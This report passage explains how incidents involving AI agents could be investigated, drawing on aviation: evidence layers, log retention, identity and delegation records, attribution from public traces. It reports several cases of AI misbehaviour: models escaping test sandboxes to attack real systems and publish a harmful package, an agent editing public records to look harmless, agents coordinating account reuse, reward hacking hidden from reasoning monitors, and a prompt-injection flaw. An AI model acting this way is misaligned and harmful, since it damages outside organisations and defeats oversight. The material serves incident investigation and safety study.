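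Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on international civil aviation sets out how countries investigate accidents. The country where an accident happens normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country, may each send a representative. At Überlingen, the BFU worked with Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russian specialists helped transcribe the Tupolev's recording, and a Boeing 757 captain from Bahrain's team helped transcribe the 757's. The BFU included an appendix for statements that differed from its own.

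Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it must not assign blame or liability. German law has the same rule. The rule is meant to help people talk more openly, since the investigator isn't building a case against them. Others can still prosecute, but they have to prove guilt themselves, under a different standard of proof. After the Überlingen accident, prosecutors ordered the examinations of the dead pilots, and a Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic company.

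Investigators also need independence from the regulator, whose decisions may be part of the cause. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975 for this reason. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the NTSB as an independent agency whose task is to establish the facts and the probable cause. That independence made it easier to list the FAA first among the causes of the Washington collision. At the time of the Jeju Air crash, by contrast, South Korea's investigators belonged to the transport ministry, which also regulated the airport with the concrete structure.

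The NTSB has few staff and cannot know every aircraft in detail, so it invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others with relevant expertise to help establish the facts. It calls this the party system. It excludes lawyers and insurers, and it writes the analysis alone. For the Washington collision, separate groups, each including representatives of the parties, transcribed the two cockpit recordings. Where a group could not agree on a word, the transcript marks it as questionable or unintelligible.

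The parties have a stake in the result, which could bias the investigation. Including rivals reduces this risk, since an airline's representative will notice if the manufacturer's representative tries to play down a warning sound. This works less well when one party holds the documents. For example, the NTSB asked the FAA why it had downgraded the Washington tower to a lower pay level in 2018, after which experienced controllers left. The FAA replied that the request was outside the scope of the investigation and provided nothing.

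### Pilots' privacy

Pilots accept cockpit voice recording, which few other professions would tolerate, and they got legal protection in return. US law forbids the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio recordings. The agency instead publishes a transcript of the relevant parts, with symbols replacing swear words and remarks unrelated to the accident. A court can order disclosure in a lawsuit, but only under restrictions.

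When the FAA proposed 25-hour recording, 37 commenters, including several pilots' unions, raised privacy concerns. They feared leaks, disciplinary action over earlier flights unrelated to an accident, and prosecution in countries that ignore Annex 13. Some also argued that crews would speak less freely, which could cause accidents. The FAA answered that its rules already prevent it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, and that it knew of no case in which it had misused one. It also said that it has no power over what airlines do with recordings they own, which leaves the unions' worry about employers largely unanswered.

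Cockpit video has met stronger resistance. The NTSB asked the FAA in 2000 and again in 2015 to require cameras, because neither existing recorder shows what was on the displays or which switch a pilot reached for. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, objects that video would be more intrusive than sound and more damaging if it leaked, and that the money would do more good elsewhere. The NTSB replies that the law protects video as it does sound, and that the lack of video has hampered several difficult investigations. The NTSB has the better argument on evidence, but the unions' strongest point is that a legal ban on release cannot retract a video that is already online.

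### How far the comparison with software agents holds

Researchers have proposed flight recorders for robots and an NTSB for AI, and much of the method used in aircraft investigations would apply. Investigators of an incident among AI agents can align logs by the messages they share. They can keep each agent's view separate, as Johnson did with the crews and the controller. They should also treat recorded words as carefully as aircraft investigators do, because an agent's written reasoning may be wrong in the same way a pilot's report can be. The Washington recordings show that the helicopter's instructor pilot reported having the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the instructor had never positively identified it.

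Choosing what to record is easier in aviation. Engineers can list in advance the physical quantities that describe an aircraft's behaviour, and those quantities constrain one another. The heights of the river surface and an airfield were enough to show that the helicopter's pressure altitude was wrong. Engineers can't write a fixed list for a software agent, because each new tool lets it do new kinds of things. Some of its actions leave a second trace in another company's log, which an investigator can compare, but there is no similar physical reference for checking why the purchasing agent thought valve prices were climbing.

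Aircraft accidents also involve few actors. Überlingen involved two crews, a controller and two TCAS computers, and people could study every word. The combined transcript for Washington covers less than 18 minutes and takes up about 40 pages. If a few hundred agents worked for a day, investigators would need software to choose which parts of the record to read, and its mistakes would carry over into the inquiry.

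Finally, investigators knew which aircraft had collided. Each had a registration, an operator and a named crew, and colleagues could recognise the voices on the recordings. In the valve case, the records led only to a job number and a shared login.

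## What a single AI agent leaves on record

In the valve case, the procurement service kept little besides its agent's requests and the prices returned. It could have kept far more, because a language model's inputs and outputs are text, and the software around it can store almost all of that text. Nobody can make so complete a record of what a pilot takes in and does.

In 2017, before today's AI agents, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka suggested giving robots an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight data recorder, that would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. A robot's maker can build such a recorder into the machine, but an AI agent has no obvious place for one because the model often runs on one company's computers, the software that calls it on another's, and the tools on several more.

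### The layers of evidence

| Layer | Question it helps answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and task instructions | What was the agent supposed to do, and under what rules? | Operator |
| Context at each step | What information did the model have when it acted? | Often nobody in full |
| Written reasoning | What did the model write about why it was acting? | Model supplier, which may pass on only a summary |
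| Tool calls and results | What did the agent do, and what came back? | Operator |
| Memory | What did the agent carry over from earlier tasks? | Operator or user |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which model acted, and can anyone rerun it? | Model supplier and operator |
| Surrounding code | Did other software change, drop or block anything? | Operator or software maker |
| Permissions | What could the agent reach, and what was it allowed to do? | Operator and the owners of the accounts it used |
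| Traces in outside systems | What effect did the agent have on others? | Other companies |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the surrounding code places before every task. The context is everything the model receives for a single step, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, recent tool results and any notes from memory. When the context grows too long, the code may replace the older parts with a summary. The transcript may then contain details that the model no longer has, so someone reading it can easily overestimate how much information the model had. Someone reading the merged timeline of the Überlingen collision can overestimate what the controller knew in the same way.

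Investigators can check an agent's transcript against the traces its actions leave in outside systems. A tool result may show a payment as successful when the bank rejected it an hour later, and only the bank's records would show the rejection.

Several of these layers would have helped in the valve case. The system prompt would show whether the procurement service had told its agent to double its requests when prices rose, or whether the model had come up with that itself. The context would show whether the old price of €36 had a date next to it.

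### Matching the evidence to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues provide a framework for deciding which of these records an inquiry needs. They adapted it from methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation, and divide the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** exist before the task begins. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt and the surrounding code.
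- **Contextual factors** belong to the situation, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a misleading web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes flaws in an agent's behaviour and does not assume that it thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors lead to errors, which lead to the harm. In the valve case, the purchasing agent made an error of understanding when it took a surcharge triggered by its own requests as a sign that the market was rising. One contextual factor was that the supplier's quotes gave a price without a reason. If the service's instructions called for doubling, they were a system factor.

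Each explanation needs its own evidence. User prompts, the material the agent read, and the tools' versions and error messages help test contextual factors. Logs from the surrounding code and notes on version changes help test system factors. Timestamped records of the model's reasoning and actions are relevant to all three groups of factors. The random seed and access to the same model are mainly useful for rerunning the incident.

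Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, an attack known as prompt injection. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Each explanation requires a different fix, but the public advisories do not contain the logs or the reasoning needed to tell which explanation is right.

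Even full access to the records may not be enough to determine the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had its own training records, but could say only that several changes, each of which seemed beneficial alone, may have contributed when combined.

### What OpenClaw left on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert read the source code of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, to find out where it might store data. They then ran it on a virtual Linux machine and compared the machine's disk from one task to the next. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining changes against what they had asked the agent to do.

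Most of the traces were in one hidden folder. It held the transcripts, the agent's notes to itself, its scheduled jobs, files that users had sent, and its settings. Dated backups of the settings help show which ones applied at a given time. The transcripts were the richest source. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and renames the transcript file, but leaves the file on the disk.

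The transcripts are easy to misread in two ways. OpenClaw can start a helper agent for part of a task, and the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who read only that file might blame a person for a request that no person made. The transcripts can also include reasoning and tool results that OpenClaw never displayed, so they are not proof that the user knew what the agent was doing.

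OpenClaw also keeps separate running logs, which are much less durable. They can show which tools the model had available, and they contain a second record of each tool call. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may indicate tampering. However, OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up or when someone changes the logging settings. Restarting the agent after an incident could therefore destroy this evidence, so an operator should copy the disk first.

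The largest gap was the context, which OpenClaw does not store in full. Investigators can recover part of it from the transcript, which records what the agent read from its memory files and wrote to them, but not changes the user made to those files directly.

Gruber and Hilgert examined only the disk, and only on one operating system, while OpenClaw's code was changing quickly. Other agents may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents, whose investigators recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of tool calls, partly because they had not looked for reasoning.

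### What common tools record, and for how long

Many companies monitor their agents with general-purpose tools. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has conventions for generative AI that define spans, or timed records, for model calls, tool calls and agent runs. In the version current at the end of 2025, spans can carry the model's name, settings such as the random seed, the amount of text going in and out, and identifiers for the conversation and the tool call. The conventions make recording the text of prompts, replies and tool calls optional, and advise against doing it by default because the text may be sensitive and very large. With those defaults, the procurement service's log would show five calls to the supplier's pricing tool and the time of each, but no quantities or prices.

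Microsoft takes a similar approach in a playbook it published in June 2026 for investigating its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services. Investigators start with metadata on who used the system, when, and which resources were involved. They then examine what data the system accessed, and finally review any alerts, such as those for suspected prompt injection. For agents, they also check how the agent was configured and what data it had permission to use. These records should often show whether an agent opened a confidential file, but they are much less useful for finding out why.

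How long logs are kept varies even more than what they contain. OpenClaw's logs may last only a day. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. In 2023 Microsoft extended the default retention period for its standard audit log from 90 days to 180.

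Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They would also keep logs longer for riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. This seems a sensible compromise, since keeping every transcript indefinitely would be costly and a theft would expose a great deal of private information. The law may also require longer retention.

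### Why the same input can lead to a different action

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely options. A small difference early on can change which tool the agent uses, and so everything that follows.

Suppose that, in the valve case, the purchasing agent had an 80% chance of doubling its request each time it saw a higher price. It doubled four times, which had a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of happening. If an investigator reran the episode with nothing changed, most runs would not end in an order for 32,000 valves.

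Fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how the computer rounds its calculations, which is enough to change the agent's choice when two options score almost equally. Gruber and Hilgert add that the context may differ because the agent's memory has changed, and that outside services may give different answers. They fixed everything they could and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically every time. When they asked it for a reminder, for example, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

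Getting a different result on a rerun does not show that the original transcript is false. Some traces are more predictable. In the OpenClaw study, the layout of folders and configuration files stayed the same from run to run.

### How far to trust written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can reveal things that its actions do not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking in coding tasks, where a model gets a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as skipping the tests that its code is supposed to pass. A second model caught reward hacking far more effectively when it read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

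A model's written reasoning is often incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert cite a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and identified cases where a model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The operator may not have the original reasoning text either. Gruber and Hilgert found that the suppliers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead.

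Training can make a model omit more from its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

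The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. An investigator who searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer, when it had become more common. Even at the start of training, the reasoning omitted about one hack in nine.

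### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

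All three incidents occurred during exercises in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic could confirm this discrepancy because it had kept both the instructions and the tool results.

The first search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic found the batch and a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, which is reassuring, though a software search can miss things, as the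 first one did.

None of this would have been possible if Anthropic had kept test transcripts only briefly. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the evidence of the April incident, the earliest of the first three, and of the January incident would have been gone before the search began.

#### What did the model believe?

In what Anthropic considers the most serious misconduct, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The transcript contains about 1,880 actions, and Anthropic could place each development precisely. The model reached the internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69. Just before action 81, it wrote that a website looked like the real internet. One action later, it wrote that uploading the package there would be wrong if the site were real, then concluded that it was probably in a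 simulation. It published the package around action 1,400.

In July, Anthropic took this reasoning largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic has since shown the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model could recognise the evidence but that its earlier context had biased its interpretation. This does not show that the model was lying, because the copies saw each result without the instruction that there was no internet access. A person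 who had been told that everything was staged might also have explained the evidence away.

Anthropic also paused the stored transcript at various points, inserted a question and had the model answer. This resembles interviewing a witness, except that each answer is newly generated and cannot be a memory of what the model was "thinking" at the time. The wording affected the answers. The share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply.

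Written reasoning can also mislead software that reads it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, those that relied on written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than newer methods, such as examining the model's internal activity, because researchers have less experience interpreting the results of those methods. An investigator can use written reasoning to decide what to check, but it does not prove what the model believed.

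Anthropic was investigating its own product, and the July reading was also the more flattering one. It has since agreed to give METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident through a trace outside the transcripts. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

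AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Network monitoring had revealed that something was wrong, but AISI needed the transcripts to determine the extent of the activity.

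AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Willison (2026) thought this made the attacks entirely unsurprising. Another possible explanation is a mistake in the task instructions, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. AISI could make this comparison because it had both the instructions and the actions for each run. AISI remains unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

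The transcripts were also more reliable than the public traces. When someone challenged the proposed code, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who visited the project's page afterwards might have seen only the edited version.

Even a complete transcript covers only one agent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found the messages and used the accounts. Anyone who read only a later transcript would see an agent using an account it had not created.

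## Tying actions to an agent, its operator and other agents

When AISI's agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had opened, their activity would have appeared in the websites' records as coming from the same users as before. Activity on an account shows only that whoever used it had the right password or key. Linking that activity to a particular agent, and the agent to its principal, requires a separate record for each link.

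| Step | Record that would establish it | How the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action to credential | The receiving service's log of which key or login made the request | The service doesn't log the key |
| Credential to running copy | The operator's list of which copy held the key at that moment | Many copies share one key, or an outsider has it |
| Running copy to model | The operator's or model supplier's record of the version in use | The only evidence is a name the agent gave itself |
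| Running copy to operator | An account with a model supplier or a cloud company | The operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines |
| Operator to principal | The instruction or contract behind the task | The task came from another agent, or the log has a job number and no customer |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the codes that let software use an online service. Only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

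A key can also point to the wrong person. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had searched the open web for API keys that people had left exposed, then used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. An investigator who traced one of those keys would find its owner, who may never have run an agent.

Even when nobody has misused a key, an operator may need to tell apart thousands of identical copies of one agent running at once. It can do this by giving each running process its own short-lived certificate. However, Otsuka and colleagues point out that such a certificate identifies the process but doesn't verify what the agent is doing. The certificate remains valid even if a web page with hidden instructions has taken over the agent.

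The name that an agent or browser reports is weak evidence of its identity. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, examined visits from software that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. The technical details of the requests fell into two distinct sets, both matching current versions of Chrome on Windows. The visitor had requested only dates for which the site had material, which suggested that it could read the listings. This was fair evidence that the visitor was an agent, but it did not indicate who operated it.

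### An identifier for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every running copy, or instance, of an AI system an ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one session, with one user and one history. The ID combines a unique identifier with attributes such as the name of the company running the system, the system's safety documentation and any earlier incidents.

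The most useful attribute for an investigator may be the link between an instance and any others it creates. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks an instance for a personalised influence campaign, and it creates many more instances, each targeting one person. Someone who receives a suspicious message sees only the instance that sent it, but if that instance's ID includes its "ancestor", an investigator can trace the whole campaign to one request.

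An ID is only useful if others can check it. Encryption stops an outsider from altering it in transit. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify, stops an outsider from inventing an ID in a company's name. Copying a genuine ID and attaching it to a different agent is harder to prevent. To guard against that, the issuer has to bind the ID to the messages the agent sends.

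Some bots already sign their requests using Web Bot Auth. The bot's operator publishes its public keys, and websites use them to verify the signature on each request. Cloudflare, which runs part of the web's infrastructure, signs requests from its own page-scanning bot this way. Cloudflare's directory also records whether a bot's operator controls it directly or end users can steer it. If users can steer it, the signature identifies the operator, but the principal could be any of the users.

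### Recording who authorised what

An ID identifies an agent, but an investigator also needs to know who gave the agent permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority that each agent receives.

Most online services handle permission with OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let an app read someone's calendar. The user approves, and the app receives a token to present with each request. This works well for one step, but if the app's agent passes the job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, an ordinary token has no place to record the chain of agents.

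*AIP* (2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol in which each delegation adds a signed block of 340 to 380 bytes to a token, so a chain of ten steps would take up less than four kilobytes. In a trial with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay. Storage and delay are therefore weak reasons not to record delegation.

In nearly all these designs, an agent may pass on no more authority than it has. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds a time limit. An agent's owner signs a credential that names the agent, its permissions and the period they cover, and can revoke it early. The design keeps ownership separate from permissions, so a human remains responsible for the agent after a permission expires.

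*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems that choose an agent's permissions automatically by comparing the meaning of the task with the permissions available. This saves work, but a bad match would give an agent too much authority and leave a record in which everything looks properly authorised.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. Even a perfect chain covers only the moment of authorisation. *Auditable Agents* notes that a delegation token does not record the retries, approvals and further handoffs that follow.

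### Following one payment

Suppose the pump manufacturer in the valve case had used such a scheme for its usual monthly order of 2,000 valves at €40 each.

| | Signer | What the signed record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer | The procurement service may spend up to €100,000 on valves this month |
| 2 | Procurement service | Copy 17 of the purchasing agent may spend up to €100,000 on valves for this manufacturer in the next hour |
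| 3 | Copy 17 | A helper agent may make one payment to the valve supplier, of up to €80,000 |
| 4 | Helper agent | A request to pay €80,000, with a fingerprint of the order |
| 5 | Payment company | A receipt with the same fingerprint |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the order's contents. If anyone changes the quantity or the price, the code no longer matches. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol already ties signed authorisations to a transaction in this way and returns receipts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies agents to merchants, so with it the supplier would have known whether a program was requesting its prices.

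An investigator can start from the receipt and work back to the helper, copy 17, the procurement service and the manufacturer, using the keys and delegations to assign responsibility. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends this kind of tracing because it avoids the question of whether an agent is "the same" one from one moment to the next.

The limits in the chain would also have blocked the €2.56 million order, but copies of an agent can exceed a limit together. If copies 17 and 18 each request €80,000 at the same time, both payments pass a check against the €100,000 limit, even though they total €160,000. To prevent this, *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money against the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential.

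If the manufacturer had set no limit, all five signatures would be valid and the company would still be ruined. The records would show which copy acted and for whom, but not why it kept doubling the order. They would also look the same if a thief had used the helper's key.

### The state of the standards

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts and guidelines in April 2026 and judged only one ready for production use. It comes from WIMSE, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) group that works on identifying running software, and a related framework, SPIFFE. SPIFFE checks a process's properties before giving it a short-lived certificate, but does not cover what the process may do.

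AIMS, an individual submission to the same IETF group, covers more of an agent's life, from creation to retirement. Its security sections were still unwritten in April.

Today an agent that uses a person's login looks exactly like that person. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has proposed "on-behalf-of" tokens that would let a service tell the two apart. The proposal relies on asking a human for consent through a separate channel, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests.

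NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper with five focus areas but no instructions for building anything, and its AI centre began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. None of the ten documents provided a way to verify a chain of delegations across organisations, which the valve case required.

### Privacy, refusal and open models

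An ID that names the user would reveal that user to every website the agent visits. Chan and colleagues suggest selective disclosure, so that a shop might learn only that an agent has a verified owner, while the authorities could obtain the name. They concede that nobody can reliably stop a recipient from passing the name on. It is safer for the operator to keep the name, much as brokers now keep the names behind customer codes in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

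Even a code that doesn't include a name lets companies track someone if it is the same on every website. An operator could instead issue a different code for each website and keep a list that connects them. This would protect users from tracking by advertisers, but investigators would need the operator's list to connect the codes.

A harder problem is that malicious agents, or their operators, can decline to identify themselves. Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs use services with restrictions, such as a cap on how often they can make financial transactions. That should work for payments, because a bank can require customers to identify themselves. It would do little for public web pages, because an agent can pass for a person using Chrome, and a site that required an ID from every visitor would lose its human readers.

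Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no supplier who could issue an ID or keep a log. Otsuka and colleagues argue that no one can enforce a unique identity for each copy without tying it to particular hardware. But the signature can come from someone other than the model's maker. If a solvent company has signed for the order, the valve supplier has little need to know which model is buying. The model's identity matters more after an incident, when an investigator wants to know whether other copies have the same flaw.

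### Complete logs that do not join up

Investigators may be unable to tell which agent in a group caused harm, even when every agent has a valid identity and a full log. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 975 pairs of simulated business tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. The two tasks in each pair had the same goal, agents, tools and starting facts, but in the harmful version one legitimate participant misused something it was allowed to control, such as its own public description.

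In one task, a $50,000 transfer needed approval from a compliance agent. A routing adviser returned a document that named a different address. The coordinating agent was supposed to treat the document as advice, but followed it as an instruction and sent the request to that address. The reply changed the payment's status from "pending review" to "approved".

The ordinary log contained the messages and the approval but did not connect the wrong address to the adviser's document. An investigator would see the approval arrive without learning why the request had gone to that address. A shared trace identifier would help group the messages, but the missing fact was a decision by the coordinator that no message contained.

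Liu and colleagues ran the tasks with agents built on OpenClaw and three different models. The agents communicated through one of three protocols, which are sets of rules for how agents find and message one another. For each harmful run, the researchers gave a language model either the protocol's own records or a fuller set, and asked it to identify the guilty agents from each.

For A2A, the protocol in the transfer example, the ordinary records had 13 groups of fields, covering messages, changes of state and results. The fuller set had ten:

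- four on planning, which covered the plan, who filled each role, how the agents chose one another, and where messages actually went;
- four on execution, which covered each agent's output, its model use, the stages of the task and the items in its context;
- two that joined the records across agents and supported replay.

The score, called F1, penalises both missing an agent that was at fault and naming one that wasn't. For example, if one agent was at fault and the model names that agent and one other, the score is 67%.

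| Protocol | How agents reach one another | Score from ordinary records | Score from fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Each agent publishes a description of itself and others contact it directly | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | Agents look up decentralised identities, then call one another | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | A central service registers agents and routes messages | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | | 29.7% | 95.5% |

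ANP's records were good for proving identity and diagnosing failed connections, but they scored zero because they did not show which agent had used a result or what happened next. BCS did best because one coordinator had access to all the traffic, although its ordinary records scored only 11.1% when the problem was an agent taking a role it had no authority to fill. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which created BCS, but the low scores of the other two have a clear technical explanation.

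The rise to 95.5% is strong evidence that links between decisions matter more than the volume of logs. Investigators of real incidents should expect worse results, because Liu and colleagues controlled every agent and could collect whatever they wanted, while separate companies would have to agree in advance to keep and share these fields. The study also excluded stolen credentials and agents that colluded.

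### Recovering authorship when the names are gone

*Auditable Agents* argues that common agent software falls far short of this standard, though its evidence is indirect. An automated scan of six prominent open-source projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. The scan did not examine the projects' logs. The paper reasons that software without basic protections is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This reasoning is convincing where agents do not verify one another, but unchecked input is weak evidence about whether a log names the right caller.

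In a test, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run recorded each call's tool, inputs and result with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. However, it recorded only the agent making the call and its session, not the full chain of agents that had passed the task along.

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is text that somebody pasted into an email or a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to mark authorship in the wording. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words towards a hidden pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, measures which key's pattern fits best, and marks a change of author where the best-fitting key changes.

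In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. Language models that inferred authorship from unmarked text assigned 19% to 32% correctly.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and tried three methods of identifying the responsible agent. The methods were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the hidden marks and 0% to 4.2% without them. *Auditable Agents* also reports these results, but it has the same lead author, so it is not independent confirmation.

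The marks improved the results considerably, but the methods still identified the wrong agent, or none, more than three-quarters of the time. Much of the difficulty remains even when the names are intact. The same methods then found the agent at fault in only 33% to 54% of the marked transcripts, because knowing who wrote each passage is not enough to tell whose mistake mattered.

The technique also requires every operator to adopt it before the incident. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the marks, and the technique would not help with an action that produces no prose, such as a payment.

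### Attribution from public traces

People outside the companies involved usually have no transcripts, keys or delegation records, but they can still learn about what agents did. In September 2026, for example, Transluce, a US non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published two investigations of agents that had sent requests through public web services.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, including attempts to break into three providers of public data: a university library in New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA, and an Australian government health institute. They saw no sign that any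 attempt had succeeded, but could not rule out success because some scans are private.

Based on shared targets, tactics and timing, they linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. For example, thousands of requests used one unusual technique, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as the known group's activity on a public wiki. The Australian link gained support on the day of publication, when Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had entered several government websites and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

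The researchers are fairly confident that agents were using the service by 6 March 2026. The evidence for earlier activity is weaker. Some scans from November 2025 targeted the same data sources, but they used simpler methods and may have come from different agents.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch live pages on request. On 17 June, agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past its filters.

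In this case, the researchers could work out the task almost exactly from the agents' requests, which specified particular states, a particular school year and the number of pupils bullied because of race. These details matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors per reported victim. The agents had apparently been looking up school statistics, with no instruction to hack anything.

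More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the same question. The tag suggests OpenAI, but anyone could add it, and any company can use a public test. Neither clue would be enough alone. Together with the known group's habits and dates, they make a good case, though a signed request would be stronger evidence.

Agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The archive, the tactics and the period all resembled the OpenAI activity, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. Another company's agents might well behave the same way if they faced a similar task and the same obstacles.

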